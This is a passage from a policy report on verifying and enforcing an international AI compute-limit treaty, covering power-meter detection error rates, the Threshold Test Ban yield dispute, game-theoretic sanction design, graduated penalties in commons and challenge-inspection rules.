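Power meters don't avoid the problem, because the energy used per operation depends on the format of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden processing even a perfect meter would fail to exclude. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they put the upper bound at 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. (It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) They also found a schedule that could hide at least 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper bound falls to 5.9% in the most favourable case. On a cluster of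 10,000 chips, even 5.9% would be enough to exceed the MIRI cap within weeks.

Re-running work can also produce errors, because chips round their results and can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Two runs of the same work may therefore not match exactly, even if nobody has cheated. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences when a finished model answers queries, by fixing the random choices, keeping the same batches and using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly, so a verifier may have to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate, and a careful cheat could try to stay within that limit. The verifier also needs a computing site that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "a tall order".

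Whistleblowers can provide information that a meter can't, but they often know only some of the facts. An engineer may know that her team used more chips than the declaration lists, but not what the chips were for. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately check the declarations about their own work, so that even someone unaware of a violation could point out a mismatch. They also suggest paying rewards only for allegations that someone else can confirm, because people might invent allegations to get a reward.

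The false alarm rate of human testimony is hard to estimate, and several reports may come from the same person. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied heavily on a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. His account passed through German and American intelligence agencies and reached the UN Security Council. He later admitted he had made it up.

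### Error rates from 2026

Researchers have begun to publish measured error rates for AI checks, though only at a very small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector to the declared work alone, which was answering queries and sitting idle, so that it would flag anything unlike it. On the test day, he hid short bursts of training among the queries. The detector caught all 188 bursts he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

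That detection rate is impressive, but the false alarm rate remains very uncertain. The one false alarm came during idle time, and the test day included less than half an hour of declared queries, so the true rate during queries could be as high as about six an hour. Even if each of 10,000 chips produced only one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

The experiment also used a tiny model, and its hiding methods did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson notes that classifiers in earlier studies identified training with 97% or 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but one classifier's detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise that was new to it. A detection probability is therefore reliable only for the kinds of disguise that testers thought to try.

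An alarm from this detector also doesn't show that anyone trained a model. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged a run that discarded everything it learned. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards.

For whole data centres, detection and false-alarm rates still come from simulation. If the operator does not try to hide training, the power-rhythm detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested catches at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute readings. That would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so they also tested a stricter method that combines readings over time. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run. At that rate, a verifier watching 100 data centres would have about one false alarm a week, provided that real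 data centres behave like the simulated ones.

### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side would monitor the other with seismometers, mostly from thousands of kilometres away. Neither had calibrated its measurements at the other's test site, and the two countries spent much of the 1980s arguing about them.

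The negotiators knew that this would be imprecise. A protocol to the treaty required both countries to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the true yields of some past explosions, so that each could calibrate its instruments. The two sides also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. But the data exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, but until ratification they lacked the data they needed to check it.

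Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, Y, from the magnitude of the waves it produces:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀ Y

The value of b is about 0.8, while a depends on the rock under the test site. American scientists knew the relationship best from their tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above older, colder rock that transmits seismic waves better, so the same explosion registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher there. With b at 0.8, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula unchanged would overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.7, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 400.

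American analysts corrected for this bias but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Moscow denied it and accused the United States of exceeding the limit too. Many American seismologists, including some at the government's weapons laboratories, thought that with the right correction, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates by about 20%, but the administration continued to accuse Moscow of violations.

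The argument was also about policy. The administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site before ratifying the treaty. Its critics suspected it of using doubts about verification to resist a complete ban on testing.

The two governments finally agreed to measure an explosion at each other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for another on 14 September. The teams placed a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the teams calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, so scientists could compare the magnitude of a Semipalatinsk test with a yield that both sides had measured at close range.

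The experiment supported the larger correction for Soviet geology. With that correction, the biggest Soviet tests appeared to be around the limit rather than two or three times that level, which removed most of the basis for claims of systematic cheating. The experiment also showed that a rival's scientists could work beside a nuclear device on terms both militaries accepted. It could not prove the exact yield of every earlier test, because one explosion doesn't calibrate a whole site and estimates always have some scatter. In June 1990 the governments signed new protocols that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

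A joint measurement that could have taken place in the 1970s settled most of the dispute. More American seismometers of the same kind would not have settled it, because every reading depended on the same doubtful correction. The parties to an AI agreement could run known jobs on each other's chips before the limits take effect, record how the meters respond, and write down the margin of error they will accept. They should also make this exchange binding from signature, so that a delay in ratification cannot stop it.

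Calibrating AI checks would be harder because computing workloads and equipment change, unlike the rock under Semipalatinsk. Kimpson found that a reference recorded in about four minutes on one day caused false alarms on 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The inspected party might also tamper with the calibration. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set his alarm threshold, detection of one type of hidden training fell from 100% to zero, and there were no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Both sides would therefore have to watch the calibration, repeat it, and test the detector with realistic examples of hidden training.

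### Whether harsher responses need more proof

Asking for a missing log does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, while suspending the treaty could destroy an agreement that the other side was keeping. Let W be the harm a response does if the accused party is innocent, and L the harm it prevents if the party is guilty. The response is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is greater than W ÷ (W + L).

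The standard of proof should generally rise with the harshness of the response. If requesting logs from a guilty party would prevent 19 times as much harm as requesting them from an innocent one could cause, a 5% probability of a violation is enough to justify the request. If suspending the treaty would do nine times as much harm to an innocent party as it would prevent from a guilty one, suspension requires a 90% probability. In the earlier example, one alarm would justify the request, but two independent alarms, which raise the probability of a violation to 84%, would not justify suspension.

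International courts apply a similar idea, although they look at the gravity of the charge. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a charge of exceptional gravity needs fully conclusive evidence. In 2003, it had ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, including one made after an American warship struck a mine. The court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and did not accept it as proof.

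An AI treaty should not tie the standard of proof only to the gravity of the charge. A secret training run at a hundred times the cap is the gravest charge a party could face, and also the one for which a slow investigation would be most dangerous to its rivals. In the calculation, greater danger increases L and so lowers the standard for any given response. A government could justify a mild step against a grave danger on fairly weak evidence, and still need strong evidence before formally declaring that the other party had cheated.

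The calculation is also easy to abuse. A government that wants to leave the treaty can exaggerate both the danger and its own certainty, and nobody can check what probability it believes. Negotiators would do better to define each standard by the evidence it requires. For example, one unexplained anomaly could entitle a party to ask questions, while a formal finding could require two kinds of evidence that do not share an instrument, a data source or an informant. A fixed rule will sometimes lead to the wrong result, but the accused party can at least see whether the accuser has followed it.

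### When certainty would come too late

A critic could object that any demanding standard of certainty suits nuclear tests better than AI. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, thought verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (Mittelsteadt 2021, *AI Verification*). The Threshold Test Ban dispute lasted for years. A developer could finish a forbidden training run and hide copies of the model before investigators were certain enough to meet such a standard.

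The objection is right that the parties cannot wait for certainty before doing anything, but they may be able to notice suspicious activity much sooner than they can explain it. In the data centre simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, an operator tried to hide training by greatly varying the work between pauses. Their cumulative test flagged 68% of these runs within an hour and all of them within six. With another version of the disguise, 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day, although in a small-scale trial this version needed 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard. A real violation might produce a strong signal within hours, while finding out what the job was, who ordered it and whether it was a mistake could take weeks.

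During those weeks, the government could ask for a temporary halt at the suspect site instead of doing nothing or ending the treaty. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for three days costs about $1.4 million. That loss is small compared with the danger of an unrestrained run, so a 25% chance of guilt could easily justify the halt.

Frequent halts would be harder to justify, since three in four would affect innocent operators, and a hostile verifier might request them just to slow a competitor. The parties would need to limit how often one side could demand a halt based on a single type of evidence.

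## Why responses might begin small

Ending the agreement for good after any detected violation would be a much simpler rule than a limited right to temporary halts, but it would probably destroy an agreement between rivals whose checks sometimes fail. The threat works in the simplest model of cooperation, and it does no harm while everyone complies.

### The threat to end cooperation for good

The political scientist Dai observes that a simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In each period, two parties choose whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each receives R (the reward). If both cheat, each receives P (the punishment). If only one cheats, it receives T (the temptation) and the other receives S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. Each party therefore does better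 in any single period by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer keeping the agreement to both cheating.

Repetition changes this because a party that cheats today can lose cooperation tomorrow. The symbol δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. Suppose each party threatens to cheat forever after the other's first violation, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. A party that always complies receives R in every period, worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats receives T once and P ever after, worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

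δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a party gains nothing by cheating if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. The condition is easier to meet when violations are discovered quickly, because a "period" is the time a cheat can receive T before the other side reacts.

This calculation assumes that each party sees exactly what the other did. If each side checks the other once a month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two fully compliant parties have almost a 10% chance each month of ending their agreement by mistake. The agreement would last about ten months on average.

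The threat is also hard to believe, because the party that carries it out falls from R to P along with the violator. A government that discovers a late declaration would much rather keep the treaty, and its rival knows that.

### Punishments that end

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a similar problem among firms in a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but each sees only the market price and not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then cooperate again. No firm cheats in the model, so every price war punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The price wars are still necessary, because cheating would become profitable if the firms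 excused low prices.

Limiting how long cooperation is suspended after an alarm can preserve more of its value. Suppose the payoffs are those above, δ is 0.9, and an alarm occurs 60% of the time when one party cheats and 5% of the time when neither does. Suspending cooperation for two periods after each alarm would not deter cheating, but three periods would. With three-period suspensions, two compliant parties would average about 2.8 per period, compared with 2.4 if the first alarm ended cooperation forever and 3 if checks were perfect.

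A shorter punishment is therefore sometimes better, but it doesn't follow that a milder one is. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that the best arrangements in Green and Porter's model can use just two levels of output, with firms moving to either the best or the worst available outcome after each price. Pearce later explained the disadvantage of milder punishments in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A milder punishment has to follow a wider range of prices to deter the same cheating, and that wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. It would be more efficient to punish severely, but only on rare and telling evidence.

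That is a serious argument against imposing small penalties on weak evidence. It applies less well to the collapse of an AI agreement. A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but two states that resumed an AI race for three periods would still have the models they trained during it.

Reciprocity is another way to limit punishment. Under tit for tat, a party copies whatever the other did last. Tit for tat did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, in which programs saw each other's moves without error. When errors are possible, A may wrongly think that B cheated and retaliate. B then answers the retaliation, and they take turns punishing each other until another error happens to stop them. A more generous version forgives some apparent violations at random. With the payoffs above, S at 0 and a δ close to 1, a party can forgive up to about a third of them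 without making cheating profitable.

Rival states have more ways to misread each other than those programs did. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compared unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation when states face several kinds of uncertainty. A rival may misrepresent its intentions, intelligence about its weapons may be poor, and a state may misinterpret even accurate intelligence. A government may also have problems of control, such as agencies that don't follow its policy. A later project summarised by Grantome, a database of research grants, used formal analysis and simulation to examine whether tacit bargaining strategies could cope with bluffing, misinterpretation and doubt about a rival's motives.

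A state in this position will start fewer races by accident if it ignores deviations too small to tell from noise and gives a limited response to larger ones.

### How costly a response must be

A limited response still has to cost enough to deter. Let g be what a party gains from cheating in one period, and C what the response costs that party. C could be a penalty, lost trade, or the value of cooperation that stops for a time. Let p be the chance that a cheater triggers the response, and ε (epsilon) the chance that a false alarm triggers it against a compliant party. A cheater gains g and expects to lose p × C, while a compliant party expects to lose ε × C. Cheating doesn't pay when g − pC is no greater than −εC, which rearranges to

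(p − ε) × C ≥ g

False alarms weaken deterrence because a party that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. If it is as likely to be punished when it complies as when it cheats, no penalty will deter it, however large.

If a violation is worth 10, p is 0.6 and ε is 0.05, the response must impose a loss C of at least 10 ÷ (0.6 − 0.05), or about 18.2, to deter it. A compliant state then expects to lose about 0.9 per period to mistaken responses. Raising C to 100 to be safe would deter nothing more in this example, but it would raise the compliant state's expected loss to 5 per period.

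The condition also limits how small a response can be. A response that causes the violator a loss of 2 would deter violations worth up to 1.1, which may include a late declaration. It would not deter a violation worth 10 unless a larger response followed.

Responding in two steps can deter cheating with less harm to compliant parties than a single response. Suppose the first alarm triggers a response that imposes a loss of 2, and confirmation by a second, independent check triggers another that imposes a loss of 25. A cheater will set off both 36% of the time and has an expected total loss of 10.2, while a compliant party's is about 0.16. The difference is just over 10, so cheating still isn't worthwhile, but the compliant party's expected loss is less than a fifth of what it would be under a single response of 18.2. This is also consistent with Pearce's point, since the severe response comes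 only after stronger evidence.

This is the best theoretical case for beginning small, but it holds only if the second check does not share a flaw with the first and happens before the cheater gets what it wants.

### Small first penalties in villages

The best-known evidence for graduated responses comes from communities that share forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on them, compared communities that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls that she could find no specific rules the successful ones had in common, so she looked for more general regularities and arrived at eight. One was graduated sanctions, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence and usually start low.

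The low first penalties in many villages puzzled Ostrom. She had studied policing for 15 years, and the economics of crime taught that an expected penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the law, much as in the condition above. These penalties were far too low for that. She concluded that they worked by giving the offender information. He learned that somebody had noticed his offence, which suggested that the monitors would catch other offenders too. He also learned that his neighbours still trusted him and wanted only a token acknowledgement. If they had let the offence pass, people who complied only because others did might have stopped complying.

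A token fine can therefore raise an offender's estimate of p, even though it adds almost nothing to C. The larger penalties that can follow it make up the rest of C. In 1621, the Dutch commons of Exel fined anyone who grazed too many sheep 6 stuivers (small coins) per sheep, and doubled the fine for a second offence. At Coevorden, from 1617, the owner of unbranded animals paid one daalder, then another if he had still not branded them after eight days, and after that he lost the animals.

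These examples come from *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021). The paper examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, and found that such escalating penalties were unusual. The proportion of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no formal sanction at all. De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested, and that commoners who governed themselves relied less on sanctions in general. But a quiet word from a neighbour, which may have been the usual first step, would have left no trace in the archives. The sample also contains no commons that failed early, so it can't show whether graduated sanctions helped commons survive.

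Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, compared successes with failures. Of the 77 cases they coded, 36 had enough information on graduated sanctions, which were present in 13 of the 17 successes and 7 of the 19 failures. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Monitoring had a much stronger association with success. Monitors who were users, or who answered to users, were present in 27 of 29 successes and 1 of 9 failures.

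These are correlations, and the causation could run either way, since a community that is already doing well can be lenient at less risk. Having graduated penalties in the rules was not enough either. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that all had them, but only the successful one applied them strictly. They also cite research in Zimbabwe, where villagers with strong social ties preferred negotiating a consensus on water use to imposing sanctions.

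A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), participants shared a resource under either strict penalties or penalties that grew with an offender's record. The graduated penalties were more effective in the long term. The results partly supported the idea that penalties work better when participants choose the system themselves.

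### How far rival powers resemble villagers

Villagers and rival states both deal with the same neighbours year after year, write their own rules, watch each other, and sometimes break a rule by accident. Many will comply only while they believe others do. An inspected state could learn from a mild response that its rival's monitoring works and that its rival still wants the agreement, much as the owner of the extra sheep did.

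The United States and China differ greatly from a village that shares a pasture, though. A village has many members, so one cheat rarely ruins the pasture, and the offender has to live among the people he cheated. Dutch and English commoners also had courts and lords above them. The two states have no such authority to turn to, and neither can expel the other as a village could expel a member.

Whether the damage can be repaired probably matters most. An overgrazed pasture can recover, but a state keeps the capability it gains from a forbidden training run. De Moor and colleagues found that rules in the Dutch commons about peat and other resources that do not grow back were more likely to carry a sanction than rules about renewable ones. The village evidence therefore supports a mild first response to small, reversible violations such as late declarations, but gives little reason for a mild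 response to a secret data centre.

### Managing noncompliance or enforcing the rules

Lawyers and political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally intend to keep their agreements. When they fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the necessary changes take time. On this "managerial" view, the sensible response is to clarify the rule, ask for information and help the state comply. Sanctions are hard to organise, and they don't help a government that doesn't know how to comply.

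George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected that a good record of compliance may show only that treaties require little. If an arms treaty lets both sides build the missiles they had already planned, both will comply without any threat of punishment. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, so g rises and C has to rise with it. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs writes that managerial scholars consider formal enforcement almost irrelevant, and he questions that conclusion.

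Counting violations will not settle the argument because, as Chayes and Chayes themselves say, nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They describe both their view and its opposite as assumptions from which research starts. Individual treaties can still provide some evidence. Under the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, in which European countries and others agreed to cut air pollution, the wording was clear, the parties had enough time, and governments with more capacity did not comply better. One would not expect that result under the managerial view. The European Union uses both approaches. The European Commission first holds talks with the member state, then goes to court if necessary, and the case can end in fines. This system has been effective against the violations it detects, but rival powers are unlikely to accept such a court.

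A strict limit on AI training would be a deep agreement, because leading developers would otherwise train much larger models. Downs's argument therefore applies to the limit itself, and an AI treaty without serious penalties would probably fail. Chayes and Chayes are more convincing about the duties surrounding the limit. Metering rules would be new and there would be many data centres, so many early discrepancies would come from confusion.

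A verifier often won't know at first whether an incorrect declaration is an honest mistake or an attempt to hide a violation. Offering to help correct the declaration can help it find out. An honest operator loses little by accepting, while an operator with a hidden training run would have to reveal the run or invent another false account. The offer is only a weak test, because a well-prepared cheat will have the false account ready.

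### When small violations add up

A party that knows responses start small can keep its violations small as well. Suppose each violation gains the party 1 and each response takes away 1. With the detection and false alarm rates used above, cheating adds only 0.55 to the party's expected losses, so it gains 0.45 on average each time and could continue indefinitely. Repeated violations can also weaken the agreement as a whole. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues warn that a norm can erode when states repeatedly violate it and nobody reacts.

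The natural reply is to count alarms cumulatively. Suppose inspectors check a site monthly, and three alarms within twelve months bring a much more serious response. A party that violates the rules every month has a 99.7% chance of reaching three alarms in the year, compared with about 2% for a party that always complies. Counting alarms distinguishes violators from compliant parties far better than any single check.

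Counting alarms works less well when violations are hard to detect, and a party that cheats in small steps will choose violations of that kind. If a check catches only 20% of small violations, a party that violates every month has only a 44% chance of setting off three alarms in a year. A country with 100 compliant sites would also have about five false alarms a month, so inspectors would have to count alarms separately for each site or count only confirmed violations. If they count by site, a violator can move its activity from one site to another.

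Some violations cannot be added together. Inspectors can sum the FLOP of several training runs, but the sum doesn't measure what researchers learned from them. Ten small experiments might produce a better training method, while one run with the same total compute might produce nothing new. A prohibited experiment, a late declaration and a refused interview also have no common unit.

### When cheating could win the race

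A more fundamental problem arises if one successful violation could give a state a decisive lead. If g were 1,000 in the earlier example, C would have to exceed 1,800, and there may be no penalty that large. A state with such a lead might also be able to stop its rival from imposing any penalty. An article in Lawfare describes a belief that the winner of the AI race could gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance", though it argues that such a race is misguided. Even if the belief is wrong, a government that holds it will be hard to deter.

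Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have modelled this problem for an AI agreement that collapses as soon as either party detects a violation. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and count both losing the race and a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, as 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

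In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep that chance near 50%.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. Above about 2.2, even a 50% chance makes cheating worthwhile, so immediate detection could not save the agreement. Aarne and Petrie estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. Fear of catastrophe raises the limit, to 75% if winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is one in three.

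They acknowledge that their assumption of all-or-nothing collapse is a simplification, and think an agreement could recover from a violation that gave the violator only a modest advantage. The violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to make up for the mistrust. But states that discovered one secret data centre would also wonder how many others there were.

If no later penalty is large enough to deter a violation, the parties have to stop it before it produces the lead. Prevention lowers the expected gain from cheating, so a smaller penalty can deter, but prevention has to be very reliable. If g is 1,000 and every violation draws a penalty of 100, prevention would still have to succeed at least 90% of the time. The first response to signs of a large hidden training run therefore has to be a temporary halt, not a token penalty.

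AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors working beside staff at laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records, could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but inspection would not help with an undeclared data centre, or with a discovery that let a developer reach the same capability using far fewer chips. Even if inspectors notice a run, someone still has to stop it. If the host government refuses, its rival may have only forcible options left, which carry their own dangers.

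Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that would block prohibited jobs, which could prevent some violations from starting. While it worked, this would be a stronger safeguard than detection. But if one state found a way around the processor, it could train whatever it liked while its rival's chips remained restricted.

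## Clarification, inspection and temporary pauses

Chips that block forbidden jobs would prevent some violations, but they wouldn't help a verifier explain an odd power reading. For inconclusive findings, Baker and colleagues list five steps of increasing severity: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious area more closely, using more intrusive checks, demanding a pause in computing, and applying part of a penalty. A verifier could take any of these steps against a party that has done nothing wrong, so it should choose between them based on how much each would burden that party and what it could reveal.

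### Five responses to an inconclusive finding

The American inspectors with unexplained power readings at a Chinese data centre would begin by asking the operator what its chips were doing at the time. An innocent operator loses some staff time and may have to describe a job it would have preferred not to discuss. Asking can clear up most honest mistakes. It is much less effective against an operator who has prepared a lie, although a false answer will contain details that inspectors can check later. Asking also tells a guilty operator what the inspectors have noticed, so the inspectors should copy and seal the meter records beforehand.

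If the answer is unconvincing, the inspectors can apply their usual methods more intensively in one place, for instance by re-running more samples of the declared work or interviewing more staff. Suppose the operator has falsified 20 of a job's 1,000 segments to cover hidden work. Re-running 10 segments chosen at random has an 18% chance of including a false one, while re-running 100 has an 88% chance. An innocent operator would have to supply ten times as much data and make engineers available to answer questions. Baker and colleagues compare this closer inspection to the IAEA's practice of having a nuclear facility measure its whole stock again, which is slow and expensive. They see some benefit in the burden, because it gives operators a reason to keep accurate records.

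More intrusive checks expose information that routine verification would keep hidden. A routine test might output only a yes or a no. During an investigation it could output more, but a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm or some of the training data. People could also read the declarations, starting with the operator's own employees. In the worst case, foreign inspectors would read the operator's code, from which they could learn far more about a job than from a power meter. The harm to an innocent developer is serious and permanent, since a rival cannot forget what it has read. Managed access would reduce that harm but not eliminate it.

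A precautionary pause is an emergency measure in which the party switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. This assures the verifier that no violation is continuing on those chips, but it does not show how they were used before the pause or whether the party has others elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues suggest applying a penalty in part, or with some probability, so that a party cannot carry out one large violation as a series of ambiguous ones. If there were a 25% chance that a party had cheated, it might receive a quarter of the usual penalty, or face a one-in-four chance of the full penalty. Both versions would mostly punish innocent parties, and a government could hardly tell its public that it had been penalized at random for something it did not do. It would be better to let unresolved findings entitle the verifier to extra inspections, which would discourage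 the same strategy and, unlike partial penalties, produce evidence.

### Deadlines and breakout times

A guilty party can keep computing until somebody stops it, so the deadlines for these steps matter. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. If the draft's Executive Council then calls a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), the party must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. They halved the time because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five days may be too long.

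The table also includes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

| Stage | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 5 days | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Launching an inspection | The Executive Council must agree by consensus | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 of 51 council members must vote for it, within 96 hours |
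| Reaching the site | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | At least 12 hours' notice, then access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | The team arrives in the country within 6 days of the request |

These deadlines are all too long to stop a large cluster from exceeding the MIRI draft's cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would pass the cap in three days, before the developer's government had to answer the first question. A cluster of 100,000 would pass it in about seven hours, before the government had to acknowledge the question.

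The deadlines work better for a much larger run. A run at a hundred times the cap would take about a month on 100,000 chips and more than nine months on 10,000. The MIRI draft allows five days for an answer and one day for access, which together would take up a fifth of the shorter run and 2% of the longer one. But the draft's articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the council's own decision, so the two governments could spend the rest of the month-long run deliberating.

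The parties could also lengthen the breakout time instead of shortening the deadlines. Scher and colleagues note that if the world destroyed its AI chips, a violator would first have to learn to make them, which might take a decade or more. They decided against this because it would also end the permitted uses of AI. A milder measure would limit how many chips a party may connect at one site, since a run on half as many chips takes twice as long. A site with 1,000 chips would need about a month to pass the cap, long enough for an exchange of questions and a visit.

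Inspectors also have to arrive before the evidence disappears. Ten thousand H100 chips normally fill 1,250 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each. A party would struggle to remove those 160 tonnes in a day unnoticed, but it could send a model's weights over a network in minutes. Under the MIRI draft, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, exempts people and private cars from such searches. That exemption suits bulky chemicals better than model weights, which a person could carry out on a drive in a pocket. For a data centre, the parties would also need a rule on network connections, perhaps requiring the operator to cut them or let inspectors log the traffic as soon as the request arrives.

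The chemical convention sets a shorter deadline than the 108-hour limit for chemical plants that the state has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of entering the country, and a briefing there may delay them by at most three hours. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. A declared data centre with resident monitors should be able to open a hall the same day, while a military base that nobody expected to be inspected would reasonably need longer.

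### Who can start or stop an inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps this rule. It works well when the suspect is a third country, because the council's first two members must both be convinced before inspectors are sent. But China, as one of those two members, could lawfully veto an inspection of its own data centre, and the other member could do the same. The two powers' independent verification efforts can draw on everything the treaty's technical body collects, but satellites and shared reports cannot give them access to a locked hall.

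Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and preparations begin at once. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

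Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a state that requests an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. China wanted inspections to be harder to launch and pressed for a two-thirds majority during the negotiations, but accepted 30 votes after talks with the United States in August 1996. The two powers have therefore already bargained over how many votes an inspection should require.

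Voting rules are of little use when there are only two parties. The INF Treaty solved this problem by giving each side a quota. In each of the first three years, either side could make 20 short-notice inspections of the other's declared sites without giving a reason or asking permission. After the inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. The MIRI draft also allows up to 20 inspections a year in each party's territory, but both powers must approve them. If each power could make some of the 20 without the other's approval, the veto would matter much less.

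An inspection quota has to be large enough to cover the false alarms that clarification doesn't settle. The country in the earlier example, with 100 compliant sites and five false alarms a month, would have 60 a year. With a quota of 20 inspections a year, clarification would have to settle at least two-thirds of them. If it settled none, the quota would run out in four months. A cheating party might even cause harmless anomalies early in the year to use up its rival's quota.

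### Inspections that nobody requests

The right to demand an inspection achieves little if governments are unwilling to use it. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reported that no member had requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although members have suspected each other of violations. The United States has publicly accused several other members, including Syria and Russia, and Cuba has accused the United States.

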